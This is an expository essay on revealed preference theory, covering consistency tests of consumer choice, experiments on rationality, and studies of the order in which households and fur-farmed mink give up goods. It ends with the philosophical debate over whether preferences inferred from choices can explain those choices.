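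Bronars took the idea of the random consumer from Gary Becker, who had shown in 1962 that some well-known regularities in demand can arise without rational buyers. The farmer who picks at random buys 2.25 pounds of cheese on average when it costs two florins and 4.5 pounds when it costs one. He buys more at the lower price only because his money goes further. If he had six florins to spend instead of nine, he would buy a third less of both goods on average, again without ranking them. Becker also considered people who try to keep buying what they bought before, as Peck (2004) explains. If a price rise makes their old basket unaffordable, they have to buy less of something, whether or not they have a ranking to guide them.

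The average choices of many random buyers can even look like those of one sensible person. In the example, their average basket is (2.25, 4.5) in May and (4.5, 2.25) in June. These baskets pass GARP and are exactly what someone who always spent half his money on each good would buy. An economist who tested only the averages would miss that one person in nine had contradicted himself.

Bronars's measure can mislead because real people who lack stable preferences presumably don't choose uniformly at random. Many people favour an even split or some other familiar point, and if the budget lines do not cross near there, even careless choices will rarely contradict one another. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also estimate the test's power from the choices people made in an experiment. One can simulate people by drawing a real choice at random for each budget, and count how often they fail the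 test.

### A large experiment

An experimenter can make it very unlikely that someone will pass by luck by choosing budgets that cross often. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) with 1,182 Dutch adults from an online panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population.

Each person made 25 choices. Each screen showed a straight line of possible ways to divide points between a blue account and a red one, and the person clicked on one of them. The computer drew the lines at random, so the rate of exchange between the accounts favored blue on some screens and red on others. It then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it chose one of the 25 rounds and paid the person 25 euro cents for each point earned in it. Nobody learned which account the computer had picked until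 the end, so luck in one round could not influence the next choice.

The choices of 269 people, or 22.8 per cent, never violated GARP. Across all participants, the average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions. Varian had suggested treating 0.95 as good enough, and 45.2 per cent of participants scored above that.

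Choi and colleagues compared these scores with those of 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. Every simulated person violated GARP, so the test had a power of essentially one against random choice, and the 269 real participants who passed it almost certainly did not pass by luck. The simulated people's average score was 0.659, and only about one in twenty of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants.

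A person can get a perfect score and still have very odd preferences. Someone who puts every point into the blue account in all 25 rounds satisfies GARP, because he acts as if only blue points mattered. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so on many screens he could have had more points in red for the same chance of winning. Choi and colleagues looked for this mistake by adding a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped. A person who treats the two accounts alike should be as consistent over all 50 choices as over the original 25. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733, so some of the choices that fitted a stable ranking were ones that hardly anyone would defend.

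People under 35 scored 0.920 on average and people over 64 scored 0.843. Scores tended to rise with education and income. Among households with the same income, education and other recorded characteristics, those whose finances were managed by a more consistent person were wealthier, by 15 to 19 per cent for each standard deviation in the score. Other differences between the households might explain this link, although it changed little when the researchers allowed for several of them. They interpret the score as a measure of how well people make decisions. If they are right, a low score may show that a person found the task difficult, not that he lacked settled preferences.

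Smaller experiments differ widely in how many people fail, partly because their budgets differ. Andreoni and colleagues describe several of them:

- Reinhard Sippel (1997) gave people ten budgets over eight goods, all of which they had to consume during the experiment. He found that 57 per cent violated GARP, though few did so badly.
- Philippe Février and Michael Visser (2004) offered six kinds of orange juice on five budgets, and 30 per cent of their subjects were inconsistent.
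- Aurelio Mattei (2000) used 20 budgets and eight goods, mostly school supplies. Fewer than 4 per cent of the people in each of his three groups scored below 0.95.
- William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry (2001) let children choose between bags of crisps and boxes of juice. Second graders did rather badly, but sixth graders were about as consistent as college students.

Violations are also common in purchases outside the laboratory. Echenique, Lee and Shum found many in supermarket scanner records, but a trader could have made little money by exploiting the violations. Mark Dean and Daniel Martin found the same pattern in a large panel of households.

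In the usual test, the economist assumes that a buyer maximises utility unless his choices contradict each other, so a test that is hard to fail favours the theory. In a newer test, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, start by assuming that the buyer chooses at random. They accept that he comes close to maximising utility only if his choices are too consistent for random behaviour. The farmer's two months in the market could never provide enough evidence for this, because a random buyer would pass the usual test so often.

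### Do tastes stay the same?

Rothbard objected that tests of this kind assume constant tastes. He argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that Samuelson's followers did not notice they were making this assumption because they mistook constancy for consistency, and he concluded that no valid theory could rest on the assumption.

His objection is correct that failing the test does not prove the farmer irrational. The receipts show that no single ranking explains both purchases, but the farmer may have changed his mind between May and June.

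Assuming that people's tastes stay constant makes the ranking a claim that later choices can refute, as with the two years of grain. Rothbard's objection that tastes may change is therefore a reason to run the test, and it does not show that economists should drop the assumption. Where tastes have changed, he should expect choices to fail the test.

He also wrote that there is no reason whatever to assume constant tastes, but the Dutch experiment provides one, at least for short periods. People whose tastes changed from one screen to the next would have chosen much as the simulated people did, and none of the simulated people got through 25 rounds without a violation. The 269 real people who did must have kept to something stable. This is good evidence that tastes hold steady over half an hour or so of choosing between two accounts, but much weaker evidence that anyone will rank cheese and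 brandy the same way for a year.

Choices made out of habit can also pass this test, as they could with the grain. If the farmer habitually spends half his money on cheese and half on brandy every month, he will pass GARP at any prices, because this split also maximises pounds of cheese multiplied by pints of brandy. Choi and colleagues accept that some of their participants may have looked consistent because they used a simple rule to cope with a complicated task, and that the ranking inferred from their choices may then not be their real one.

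### What a failure can be blamed on

When someone fails, the economist knows that at least one of her assumptions is false, but not which. The farmer's purchases of (4,1) and (1,4) have several innocent explanations besides a change of taste:

- He did not finish the cheese he bought in May, and so he needed little in June.
- His wife did the shopping in June. She likes brandy and he likes cheese, and each of them has a perfectly stable ranking.
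- He had guests in June who drank.
- The economist copied down the wrong price.

A person who fails the test may also have made a mistake. Choi and colleagues mention people who miscalculate their payoffs or click on the wrong point, and people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. They add that a person's preferences may depend on something the economist does not record, such as what he had come to expect. He will still pass if that stays fixed, but he may fail if it changes between choices, even though he would always choose the same way in the same circumstances.

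The economist may also have drawn the budget wrongly. She treated nine florins as all the farmer had to spend, but he presumably buys other things, and he could have moved money between them and his cheese and brandy. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura and colleagues, 2017) develops a test for this situation. It assumes that a buyer weighs the observed goods against the money he gives up for them, and it checks whether his choices imply contradictory preferences between prices. If he could have bought his June basket for less in May, then May's prices were better for him. The farmer fails this test as well, since he could have bought each month's basket for less in the other month. The paper did find support for its model in national survey data on the spending of real households.

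A good experiment rules out many of the excuses in advance. In the Dutch study, each participant chose alone, could not store the points for a later round, and saw the whole budget on the screen. Participants could still have made mistakes, changed their expectations or lacked settled preferences. An economist with only a household's receipts has more explanations to consider, and more need to decide beforehand which ones she would accept.

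### Learning the ranking from a finite number of choices

If the purchases pass, the economist knows that some ranking fits them, and she wants to know which. She can already work out some comparisons that the farmer never made directly. His purchase of (2,5) in May shows that he ranks it above (1,4). In June he bought (1,4) when he could have had (7,1) for the same nine florins, so he ranks (1,4) at least as high as (7,1). He therefore ranks (2,5) above (7,1), although (7,1) would have cost fifteen florins in May and he never had to choose between them.

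Two purchases leave most comparisons open. The utility function from Afriat's inequalities gives (12,1) a value of 5 and (2,5) a value of 3, so it ranks the basket with twelve pounds of cheese higher. But the farmer might instead always want three more pints of brandy than pounds of cheese and have no use for any extra of either. With those preferences he would have bought the same two baskets but ranked (2,5) far above (12,1), so the economist cannot tell from his purchases which preferences he has.

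An experimenter might hope to settle the matter by collecting more choices. In *Preference Identification* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, Chambers and colleagues show that this can fail. They imagine someone who always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 1. The experimenter asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If she had the answers for every such pair, and assumed that similar options have similar places in the ranking, she could be sure that the person does not put 0 above 1. But after any finite number of answers, she can still find a ranking that fits them all and puts 0 above 1. As the answers accumulate, the rankings she finds may even approach complete indifference.

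She can rule this out by limiting the rankings she considers. One way is to assume that more of a good thing is always better, if people agree on what the good things are. Chambers and colleagues also give a broader condition, called *local strictness*. Whenever a person likes one option at least as much as another, there must be a pair of options very close to these two in which he strictly prefers one to the other. Under this and some technical conditions, every ranking that fits the choices she observes gets closer to the true one as she observes more of them, provided they are spread closely enough over all the options.

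The same holds if the person sometimes makes mistakes, as long as he is more likely than not to pick the option he prefers. She then looks for the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of his choices. She does not need to know how often he makes mistakes, but she does have to assume that his ranking stays the same across all his choices.

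## From an order of preference to the urgency of wants

Even if the economist has watched the farmer long enough to know his whole ranking, she cannot learn from it how large the gaps between his wants are. Yet people who call one want urgent and another trivial usually also mean that the gap between them is large. Say that the farmer, with his bread secure, ranks a coat first, then a stove, a lamp, a jug of brandy and a parrot. The numbers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 99, 98, 2, 1 both describe this ranking. Every step down matters equally on the first list, while on the second the coat, the stove and the lamp are almost equally important and the brandy and the parrot hardly matter.

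A neighbour who wants to give the farmer a present can choose either the coat, the brandy and the parrot, or the stove and the lamp, and she would like to know which list is right. If the values add, the three things are the better present on the first list (8 against 7) and much the worse on the second (103 against 197). The economist could learn something about the gaps by offering the farmer the same two bundles and seeing which he takes. But she has to assume that the values add, and a man with a warm coat may care less about a stove. Afriat's utility numbers do not determine which list is right either, because many sets of them fit the same purchases.

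### Choices between lotteries

Economists usually try to measure the gaps between the options a person has ranked by offering him choices between lotteries. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out conditions under which this succeeds. The person must be able to rank all the lotteries on offer, without cycles. For any three prizes, he must like some lottery between the best and the worst exactly as much as getting the middle one for certain. Mixing the same chance of a third prize into two lotteries must not change which one he prefers. A person who meets these conditions chooses as if each prize had a utility number and he always took the lottery with the highest *expected utility*, the average of its prizes' utility numbers weighted by their chances.

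The economist can use this to place the lamp between the coat and the parrot. She offers the farmer either the lamp for certain or a ticket that wins the coat with probability *p* and the parrot otherwise, and she varies *p* until he does not mind which he takes. At that point

u(lamp) = *p* × u(coat) + (1 − *p*) × u(parrot).

This happens when *p* is one half on the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and when *p* is 97/99, or about 98 per cent, on the list 100, 99, 98, 2, 1. A single offer can distinguish the two lists. If the ticket has a three in four chance of winning the coat, its expected utility is 4 on the first list, which is more than the lamp's 3, but 75.25 on the second, which is less than the lamp's 98.

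Lotteries fix only the relative size of the gaps. If the economist adds 10 to every number on the first list, the coat gets 15 and the parrot 11, but the farmer makes the same choices. She therefore cannot say that the coat matters five times as much to him as the parrot, or more to him than to his neighbour.

The economist also has to decide what the gaps between the numbers measure. Suppose that the coat, the lamp and the parrot matter to the farmer in the proportions 5, 3 and 1, but that he hates uncertainty and chooses between lotteries as if the numbers were −1/5, −1/3 and −1. He will then give up the lamp for a gamble between the coat and the parrot only if the chance of the coat is at least five in six. Offered three in four, he keeps the lamp, and the economist concludes that he wants a lamp nearly as much as a coat. His choices fit expected utility perfectly, so she cannot tell from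 them that she has measured his dislike of risk together with the strength of his wants.

If she replies that the strength of a want is just whatever number predicts his choices between lotteries, her definition is circular again.

In the standard model of saving, a household maximises the expected sum of its yearly utilities, so the same curvature of the yearly utility function determines both how much it dislikes risk and how reluctantly it moves spending from one year to another. Crossley and Low (2011), in *Is the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Constant?*, note that in this model the usual measure of willingness to shift spending over time is one divided by the usual measure of aversion to risk. But a real farmer might refuse every gamble and still be content to live on porridge for ten years to buy a second field. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed a more general model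 that allows for this by using one function for risk and another for time. The economist then has two candidate measures of curvature, and no obvious reason to take either as the measure of how much the farmer wants things.

Sometimes an assumption supplies the gaps without any lottery. Economists often assume, for convenience, that rich and poor households are equally willing to shift a given percentage of their spending between years. Crossley and Low prove that if this is so, and if households divide their budgets differently as they get richer, those differences exactly determine the willingness to shift spending. Nobody has to observe a change in the interest rate, which is the price of spending now instead of later. The assumption rules out every renumbering that keeps a household's ranking of baskets, except a change of zero and unit, so the curvature comes from the assumption. Real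 households' budgets vary with income in more complicated ways than the assumption allows, and Crossley and Low conclude that it is false.

### When the most valued thing goes first

An economist who has given up on measuring the gaps between wants may still hope to infer their order from the order in which a household cuts its spending. This works for the farmer's sacks of grain because each use takes one sack, but the things in a household budget cost different amounts.

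For example, a household might choose among three items, A, B and C, which cost 6, 4 and 5 florins and are worth 9, 7 and 8 to it. It either buys an item or does without it, and the value of a set is the sum of the values of its items. The household always buys the most valuable set it can afford.

| Florins to spend | The household buys | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | A, B and C | 24 |
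| 11 to 14 | A and C | 17 |
| 10 | A and B | 16 |
| 9 | B and C | 15 |
| 6 to 8 | A | 9 |
| 5 | C | 8 |
| 4 | B | 7 |

An economist who first observes the household when it has ten florins sees it buy A and B. When it loses one florin, it gives up A, the item it values most, and buys B and C, because together they are worth more to it than anything else nine florins will buy. If it loses another florin, it buys A again and gives up both B and C. The household has not changed its mind or made a mistake at any point. The order of cuts is misleading here even though each item is useful by itself, whereas in McCulloch's case of the cow and the hens it was misleading because a want needed several units of a good before the good gave any benefit.

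If the household can buy fractions of each item, its cuts become more orderly, but the inference from them gets worse. Suppose half an item costs half as much and is worth half as much. The household will then cut whatever gives it the least value per florin, starting with A at 1.5, then C at 1.6 and B at 1.75. It would give up the most valued item first and the least valued last.

A cut therefore shows what the household can do without for the money saved. An economist who knows the prices can allow for them, or she can look for cases in which the items cost the same. If each item cost 5 florins, the household would give up B, then C, then A, and she would be right to call B the least wanted.

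The money a family saves by giving something up is not always proportional to its price. Deutsch, Lazar and Silber (2013), in *Becoming poor and the cutback in the demand for health services in Israel*, point out that what families give up depends partly on how easily they can turn it into cash, by selling it or by not using it. For example, a tenant can save money immediately by postponing a visit to the dentist, but he cannot save a tenth of his rent by giving up a tenth of his flat.

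### Luxuries and things that can wait

Many spending cuts are postponements. In *Luxuries Are Easier to Postpone*, Browning and Crossley (2000) derive a link between what people put off and what they buy more of as they grow richer. A good's income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases of it rise when the budget rises by one per cent. Economists call a good a luxury if its income elasticity is above one. Browning and Crossley show that if utility is additively separable, the income elasticities of all goods are proportional to how much purchases of them respond to price when the value of an extra florin is held constant.

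Additive separability means that total utility is a sum with one term for each good, so that how much a person enjoys bread does not depend on how much tobacco he has. The reasoning is then short. The household buys each good *i* until

uᵢ′(qᵢ) = λpᵢ,

where uᵢ′ is what a little more of the good adds to utility, qᵢ is the quantity, pᵢ is the price and λ is what an extra florin is worth. In a hard year λ rises. The right-hand side goes up by the same percentage for every good, and the household cuts each good until the left-hand side catches up.

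If λ rises by 10 per cent, and cutting food by 4 per cent makes a little more food worth 10 per cent more, the household cuts food by 4 per cent. The value of a little more travel may rise more slowly as the household travels less, so it may have to cut travel by 12 per cent. If the price of travel rises by 10 per cent while λ stays the same, the equation for travel changes in the same way, and the household again cuts travel by 12 per cent. A change in income also works through λ, so travel is three times as sensitive to income as food is. When money is short for a while, people cut back most on the goods they buy more of when they are rich, and they can catch up on them later.

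This gives the economist a prediction she can test against separate evidence. She can identify luxuries by comparing what households buy at different incomes, and then check whether people put off buying those goods in a bad year.

Travel is easy to postpone in the example because the last few trips matter little more than the ones the household has already dropped, so postponing it shows only how urgent those last trips are. The household may still value its yearly visit to a distant parent above nearly everything else it buys. Böhm-Bawerk's owner likewise gave up one use of a good and kept the most important one.

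Additive separability is also a strong assumption for all goods at once. A family that turns down the heating may want warmer clothes, and a family that sells its car has no use for petrol. Durable goods raise a further difficulty because people can put off replacing a sofa while they still have the old one, which has little to do with whether sofas are luxuries.

### Estimating an order of cuts

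The French economist René Roy suggested in 1930 that one could find a person's order of priorities by imagining that his income falls little by little, at constant prices, until he has to give up the goods he thinks least indispensable. Researchers can rarely watch one household go through every stage of this process, so they compare households at different stages.

The economist Jacob Paroush devised the most common method in the 1960s to find the order in which Israeli families acquired goods such as refrigerators and washing machines. He built on the work of Louis Guttman, who had studied tests in which everyone who can answer a hard question can also answer the easier ones, so that a person's score shows which questions they got right. Others later reversed Paroush's method to study the order in which households cut back.

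Suppose households give up holidays first, then new furniture, new clothes, heating and decent shoes, in that order. A household may have given up nothing, only holidays, holidays and furniture, and so on up to all five, which makes six possible patterns. Without an order, a household could lack any combination of the five items, which makes 2⁵ = 32 patterns. The order rules out 26 of these, including any in which a household has holidays but no heating.

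Paroush counted how many answers one would have to change to bring each household back to the nearest permitted pattern. A household that lacks only heating needs one change, and one that lacks clothes and heating but has the other three items needs two. The researcher adds up the changes for all the households, divides by the total number of answers and subtracts the result from one. This gives the *coefficient of reproducibility*, which is 1 when no answers need changing. She repeats the calculation for every possible order of the items and keeps the order with the highest score. There are 120 possible orders with five items and more than six billion with thirteen. Researchers usually want a score of at least 0.9.

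That threshold is less demanding than it sounds. With five items, no household can be more than two changes from a permitted pattern, so the score cannot fall below 0.6. If all 32 patterns were equally common, any order would score about 0.78. A high score is also easy to get where people lack few of the items. If they lack one item in ten on average, changing a tenth of the answers would give everyone the permitted pattern of lacking nothing, so every order would score at least 0.9, including one that puts shoes first and holidays last.

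*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, drops the idea of a fixed pattern. It supposes that each household has some level of deprivation, θ, that nobody observes directly, and that the chance of lacking an item rises with it along an S-shaped curve:

P(lacks the item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − l))).

The number *l* is the level of deprivation at which half of households lack the item, and *d* is the steepness of the curve. Researchers estimate both from the pattern of answers and then rank the items by *l*, starting with those that households lose at low levels of deprivation.

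In the simplest version, named after Georg Rasch, all the curves are equally steep, and the items are ranked simply by how many people lack them. If the curves differ in steepness, they can cross. At a deprivation level of 0, an item with *l* = 1 and *d* = 1 is missing from 27 per cent of households, and an item with *l* = 3 and *d* = 1.5 from 1 per cent. At a level of 2, the figures are 73 and 82 per cent, so the second item is more likely to be missing although it comes later in the order.

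Because both methods assume that one ladder suits everybody and use the same answers, their agreement is only weak evidence that households moved down the ladder in the order the methods give. It does show that the order does not depend much on the arithmetic.

### What Europeans say they cannot afford

The largest study of this kind is Guio and Pomati (2014), in *How do European citizens cope with economic shock?*, who used a 2009 survey of living conditions in the 27 countries then in the European Union. It covered thirteen things that people might have to do without for lack of money. Paroush's method put them in this order for the EU as a whole, starting with what went first:

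1. A week's annual holiday away from home
2. The ability to meet unexpected expenses
3. Replacing worn-out furniture
4. A little pocket money each week
5. Regular leisure activities
6. A drink or meal with friends or family once a month
7. New clothes to replace worn-out ones
8. Meat, chicken, fish or a vegetarian equivalent every second day
9. A warm home
10. Keeping up with rent, mortgage, bills and instalments
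11. A car
12. A computer and internet connection
13. Two pairs of properly fitting shoes

Nine out of ten people who could not afford the shoes could not afford a holiday either, while fewer than one in ten of those who could not afford a holiday lacked the shoes. Holidays were among the first three items people went without in every country, and unexpected expenses were among the first four everywhere except Portugal and Romania. Shoes came eighth or later in every country, and last in thirteen of them. *Material deprivation in Europe* (Deutsch, Guio and colleagues, 2015) found that item response theory gave similar results.

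The middle of the list is much less settled. A warm home came second in Bulgaria and third in Portugal, but last in Estonia and Slovakia. This need not mean that Bulgarians care less about warmth than Estonians, since homes may be harder to heat in one place and the cold harder to bear in another. A regular meal with meat or fish came fourth in the Czech Republic and last in Spain. Guio and Pomati's item response curves for meals, warmth, arrears and cars lay so close together that they called the items' positions exchangeable. Roy had expected something like this. He thought people would share an order of priority among broad groups of goods, and individual tastes would decide the order within each group.

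The national orders scored from 0.88 in Romania to 0.98 in Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Few people are deprived in those last five countries, so even a poor order would have scored high there.

A second analysis makes this worry more serious. Guio and Pomati followed the same people in 20 countries from 2009 to 2011, using the six items for which they had data in each year. They ranked all 720 possible orders of the six items by how well they fitted each country's data, to see where the EU order came. It was the best in Poland, and among the best 54 in 18 countries. It did worst in Finland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, four of the five countries with the near-perfect scores. Where hardly anyone goes without, many orders fit almost equally well, so the data provide little evidence about which is right.

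Following the same people does deal with one weakness of the main survey, which compared poor households with less poor ones at one time and could not show that anyone had moved from one state to the other. In nearly every country, the three-year data gave the same order as the 2009 survey or one very close to it. Guio and Pomati also came closer to the case of the farmer who loses a sack by looking at people in households where somebody had lost a job between 2008 and 2011 and had not gone back to work. The shares who could not afford a holiday or an unexpected expense rose most, followed by the shares without regular meat or fish and without a warm home.

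Even so, the survey records what people say they cannot afford, not what they chose. A family that gave up holidays to keep its car gives the same answer as a family that has never been able to pay for a holiday. "Cannot afford" is also a judgment, since one household may say it about a holiday that another with the same income would borrow to pay for. And households do not decide to give up the ability to meet an unexpected expense. They lose it when their savings run out, whatever they spent the money on.

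Prices also affect the order. A week away costs far more than a pair of shoes, so a family saves more by giving it up and might do so first even if it loved its holidays. But price can't explain the whole order, because people give up a small weekly sum to spend on themselves well before they give up a car. Guio and Pomati take the results as evidence against the claim that people are poor because they spend erratically. The survey supports a modest version of this conclusion, since very few people go on holiday but lack decent shoes. Showing how much more people want the shoes would require data on prices and purchases.

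### Food, medicine and the dentist

Israel's 2003 Social Survey covered more specific cutbacks, including cutbacks in health care. Interviewers asked roughly 7,500 people aged 20 and over whether, in the past twelve months, they had gone without things such as clothes, dental work, medicine or food because they could not afford them. Too few people had answered every question for Deutsch and colleagues to use all the items at once, so they applied Paroush's method to several sets of items.

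| Items included | Order of cuts | People who fit it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Four, none of them health care | Clothing or shoes; heating or cooling; food; electricity or phone | 84% |
| Six | Clothing or shoes; dental work; heating or cooling; food; prescription drugs; electricity or phone | 64% |
| Seven, with other medical treatment | Clothing or shoes; heating or cooling; dental work; food; other medical treatment; prescription drugs; electricity or phone | 58% |
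| Seven, with extra health insurance | Clothing or shoes; dental work; extra health insurance; heating or cooling; prescription drugs; food; electricity or phone | 49% |

The fit was bound to fall as the researchers added items, since an order of four items permits 5 of 16 patterns and an order of seven only 8 of 128. But the 64 per cent who fitted the order of six items include many people who would have fitted any order, since 44.6 per cent of them had given up nothing and 4.3 per cent had given up everything. Among the people who had given up some of the six things and kept others, a little under half fitted the order exactly. That is still far more than the 8 per cent one would expect if all the mixed patterns were equally common, so there is a tendency to cut things in this order.

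Food and prescription drugs also change places when extra health insurance is added to the six items. Food goes before medicine in the shorter list and after it in the longer one. Dropping people who had not answered the extra question left only 328 who fitted the longer order, compared with 1,837 for the six items, so the two analyses describe different groups. There may also be no single right order. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that a poor family with very young children may give up some medical care before food, while an elderly person who suddenly falls ill may put medicine before food. If the sample includes both kinds of household, the method picks one order and counts departures from it as errors.

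They call a list of what people gave up over a year a rough and unreliable guide to what went first, and warn that their study "cannot by itself reveal the relative value that households place on goods". The survey also asked whether somebody had disconnected the electricity or the phone over unpaid bills. Disconnection is the company's decision, so its place at the end of the order depends partly on how long the company was prepared to wait.

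A 2013 survey in Israel asked similar questions about thirteen kinds of spending. From 2,416 observations, both methods ranked clothes and shoes as the first to be cut and hobbies or leisure as the second, with food, hot meals, medical treatment and prescription drugs last. They disagreed about whether prescription drugs or medical treatment came at the very end. The order scored 0.91 on Paroush's measure. About two-thirds of the households had cut nothing.

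Shoes come first in both Israeli surveys and last in the European one. The Israeli respondents were reporting whether they had forgone a purchase of clothes or shoes at any time in a year, while the Europeans were reporting whether they lacked two decent pairs. This difference fits Böhm-Bawerk's view that people rank particular wants, never whole kinds of want. Whoever writes the questionnaire decides which want "shoes" stands for, and that choice can move shoes from one end of the order to the other.

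### Making mink pay

Experimenters who work with animals can avoid several of these problems. They can require the same effort for different things, increase it step by step, and watch what the animal does instead of asking how much effort it can manage. The best-known example, *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001), examined whether mink still wanted to do things that a farm cage prevents, after some seventy generations of breeding on fur farms.

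The researchers gave each of sixteen mink, eight male and eight female according to Science News' *Consumer survey*, its own set of compartments. Some held things the mink might want, such as a pool of water, toys to chew or hay, and the mink had to push open a weighted door to get in. Mason's conference abstract *Using economic techniques* reports weights from zero to about two kilograms, more than an average mink weighs, and each stayed on the door for seven days. The mink lived in these set-ups for a long time and had no other access to the water or the toys, so a mink could not avoid the door by waiting to swim elsewhere.

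Mason and her colleagues calculated four measures from the mink's pushes on the weighted doors. The total expenditure was all the weight a mink pushed to reach a resource, and the reservation price was the most it would push. The consumer surplus estimated how much more weight it would have been willing to push than it did. The elasticity of demand measured how quickly its visits fell off as the door got heavier. Mason and her colleagues report that the pool came first on all four measures. According to Science News, the mink pushed 17 per cent more weight in total for the pool than for the hay compartment, which came second.

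The mink must push a weighted door to reach any of the resources, so a resource cannot rank higher just because it is cheap, as it can in a household budget. But the experimenter may still miss some of the effort involved. Mason found that elasticity depended on how much effort a resource took to begin with. Suppose that getting to a compartment and using it takes as much effort as pushing 500 grams. If the experimenter then raises the door's weight from 500 grams to a kilogram, the mink's total effort rises by only half, and its demand will look less elastic than it is.

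The experiment gives an order of preference and a rate of exchange between swimming and effort, much as Hicks and Allen had asked for rates of exchange between goods. The weights don't measure how strongly a mink wants something. A mink that will push 1,200 grams for one thing and 1,000 for another wants the first more, but not necessarily a fifth more, because a door that is a fifth heavier may be more than a fifth harder to open.

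The four measures agreed well, but they were all based on the same pushing by the mink, so the researchers also looked for evidence that did not depend on the animals' choices. They shut the mink out of particular compartments and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. When the mink could not reach the pool, their cortisol rose, and Mason and colleagues could not distinguish this response from the one caused by going without food. Science News gives the rise as 33 per cent, but Scientific American's *How to Keep Mink Happy* gives it as 50. Shutting the mink out of the hay compartment produced no such rise.

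The mink could have pushed hardest for the pool and still shown no stress without it, or just as much stress without the hay. Either result would have been a reason to doubt that hard pushing was a sign of an urgent want. The researchers can avoid the evidential circle because they also measured the hormone, whereas an economist who knows only a household's cuts has no such independent evidence.

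The comparison with food also gives some idea of how strong a want is, which a ranking of pools, toys and hay cannot. *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed* (2017) reports a similar comparison in cattle. The match in hormones is limited evidence of equal urgency, though, because a day without swimming may raise a mink's cortisol as much as a day without food even if only the lack of food would kill it within a month. Science News adds that the rise appeared in mink that already knew the pool was there, so the test does not show whether a mink that has never swum misses the water.

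## Whether preferences read from choices can explain those choices

Mason and her colleagues measured a hormone, a kind of evidence that some economists would refuse to consider for people. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that economists should test their theories only against what people choose. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), also attribute to them the claim that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. An economist who accepts both claims can still record that the farmer prefers brandy to parrots. Her view of what a preference is determines whether she can also say that he gave up the parrots because he preferred the brandy.

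In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes several views called revealed preference. The term can mean the research programme that Samuelson began in order to rid economics of utility, and which ended up producing methods for constructing utility functions from purchases. It can also mean the thesis that economists should consider only choices as evidence, or the thesis that preferences are only patterns in choices.

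The methods raise no explanatory problem by themselves, because an economist can use Afriat's inequalities to forecast what the farmer will buy without claiming to explain why he buys it. If she looks only at choices, she will have trouble checking her ranking, but she may still believe that the choices are signs of something in the farmer's mind, just as an astronomer who studies only light believes in stars. The explanation becomes circular if the preference simply is the pattern of his choices, because "He gave up the parrots because he preferred the brandy" then seems to mean that he gave up the parrots because he gave them up.

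Philosophers use *behaviourism* for the view that preferences are patterns of choice, and *mentalism* for the view that they are states of mind. This behaviourism applies only to the word "preference" as economists use it. Beck notes that a behaviourist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, and mean something about her state of mind, as long as she uses the word differently at work. But at work she cannot conclude from the farmer's ranking that he would miss the brandy more than the parrots, because in her technical sense he prefers the brandy whether or not he would miss it.

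### The arguments from causality and belief

Critics of behaviourism often use the *argument from causality*. Economists cite preferences as causes of choices, and nothing can cause itself, so a preference that is only a pattern of choice cannot be the cause they have in mind.

Some behaviourists accept this. The economist Ken Binmore uses the name "Causal Utility Fallacy" for the mistake of saying that someone picks one thing over another because it has more utility for her, or even because she prefers it. In his view, her picking it is our reason for saying that she prefers it. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) lists him among those who defend revealed preference as a means of forecasting. The argument from causality gives him no reason to expect his forecasts to fail.

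The reasoning is also less circular than it looks, because a pattern contains more than one choice. Suppose the farmer has given up the parrots first in each of the last ten bad years. Saying that he gave them up this year because he always does at least rules out a whim or an accident. This doesn't explain why he always does it, which most people who wanted an explanation would ask next.

The *argument from belief* is a problem for forecasts as well. Beck takes an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would expect her to eat it again, and would probably be wrong. We can't infer her preferences from what she ate unless we know what she thought she was eating.

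The economist cannot solve this problem by inferring Sam's beliefs from her behaviour too. Her taking a spoonful is equally consistent with liking avocado and mistaking the paste for it, or liking wasabi and knowing what it is. The economist needs to know either her preference or her belief to infer the other. This is easy to overlook in the theory of consumer choice, where economists usually assume that buyers know everything relevant about the goods. The tests on the farmer's cheese and brandy relied on the assumption that he knew what was in the jug.

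### Explanation as unification

In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) responded to the charges that revealed preferences are not causes and that they explain choices by the choices themselves. She argued that both charges assume a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject, in favour of the view that to explain facts is to unify them.

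The philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher developed this account of explanation in the 1970s and 1980s. In Kitcher's version, scientists explain facts by deriving as many of them as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. Newton's laws do well by this standard because physicists can derive the tides, the orbit of the Moon and the fall of an apple from them in much the same way. A ranking of the farmer's five uses may do something similar on a small scale. From that one ranking, an economist can derive what he drops after any number of losses in any number of years, without saying what caused him to drop it.

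Kitcher saw that this account might allow facts to explain themselves, since a single pattern of argument, deriving each fact from itself, would cover everything. He answered that such a pattern unifies very little, because it places no restriction on what we can derive. The same answer separates good uses of the farmer's ranking from bad ones. An economist who reads the ranking off one year's cuts has unified nothing, because she could have read a ranking off any cuts. If the ranking then fits the cuts of the next nine years, she has derived those cuts from the first year's.

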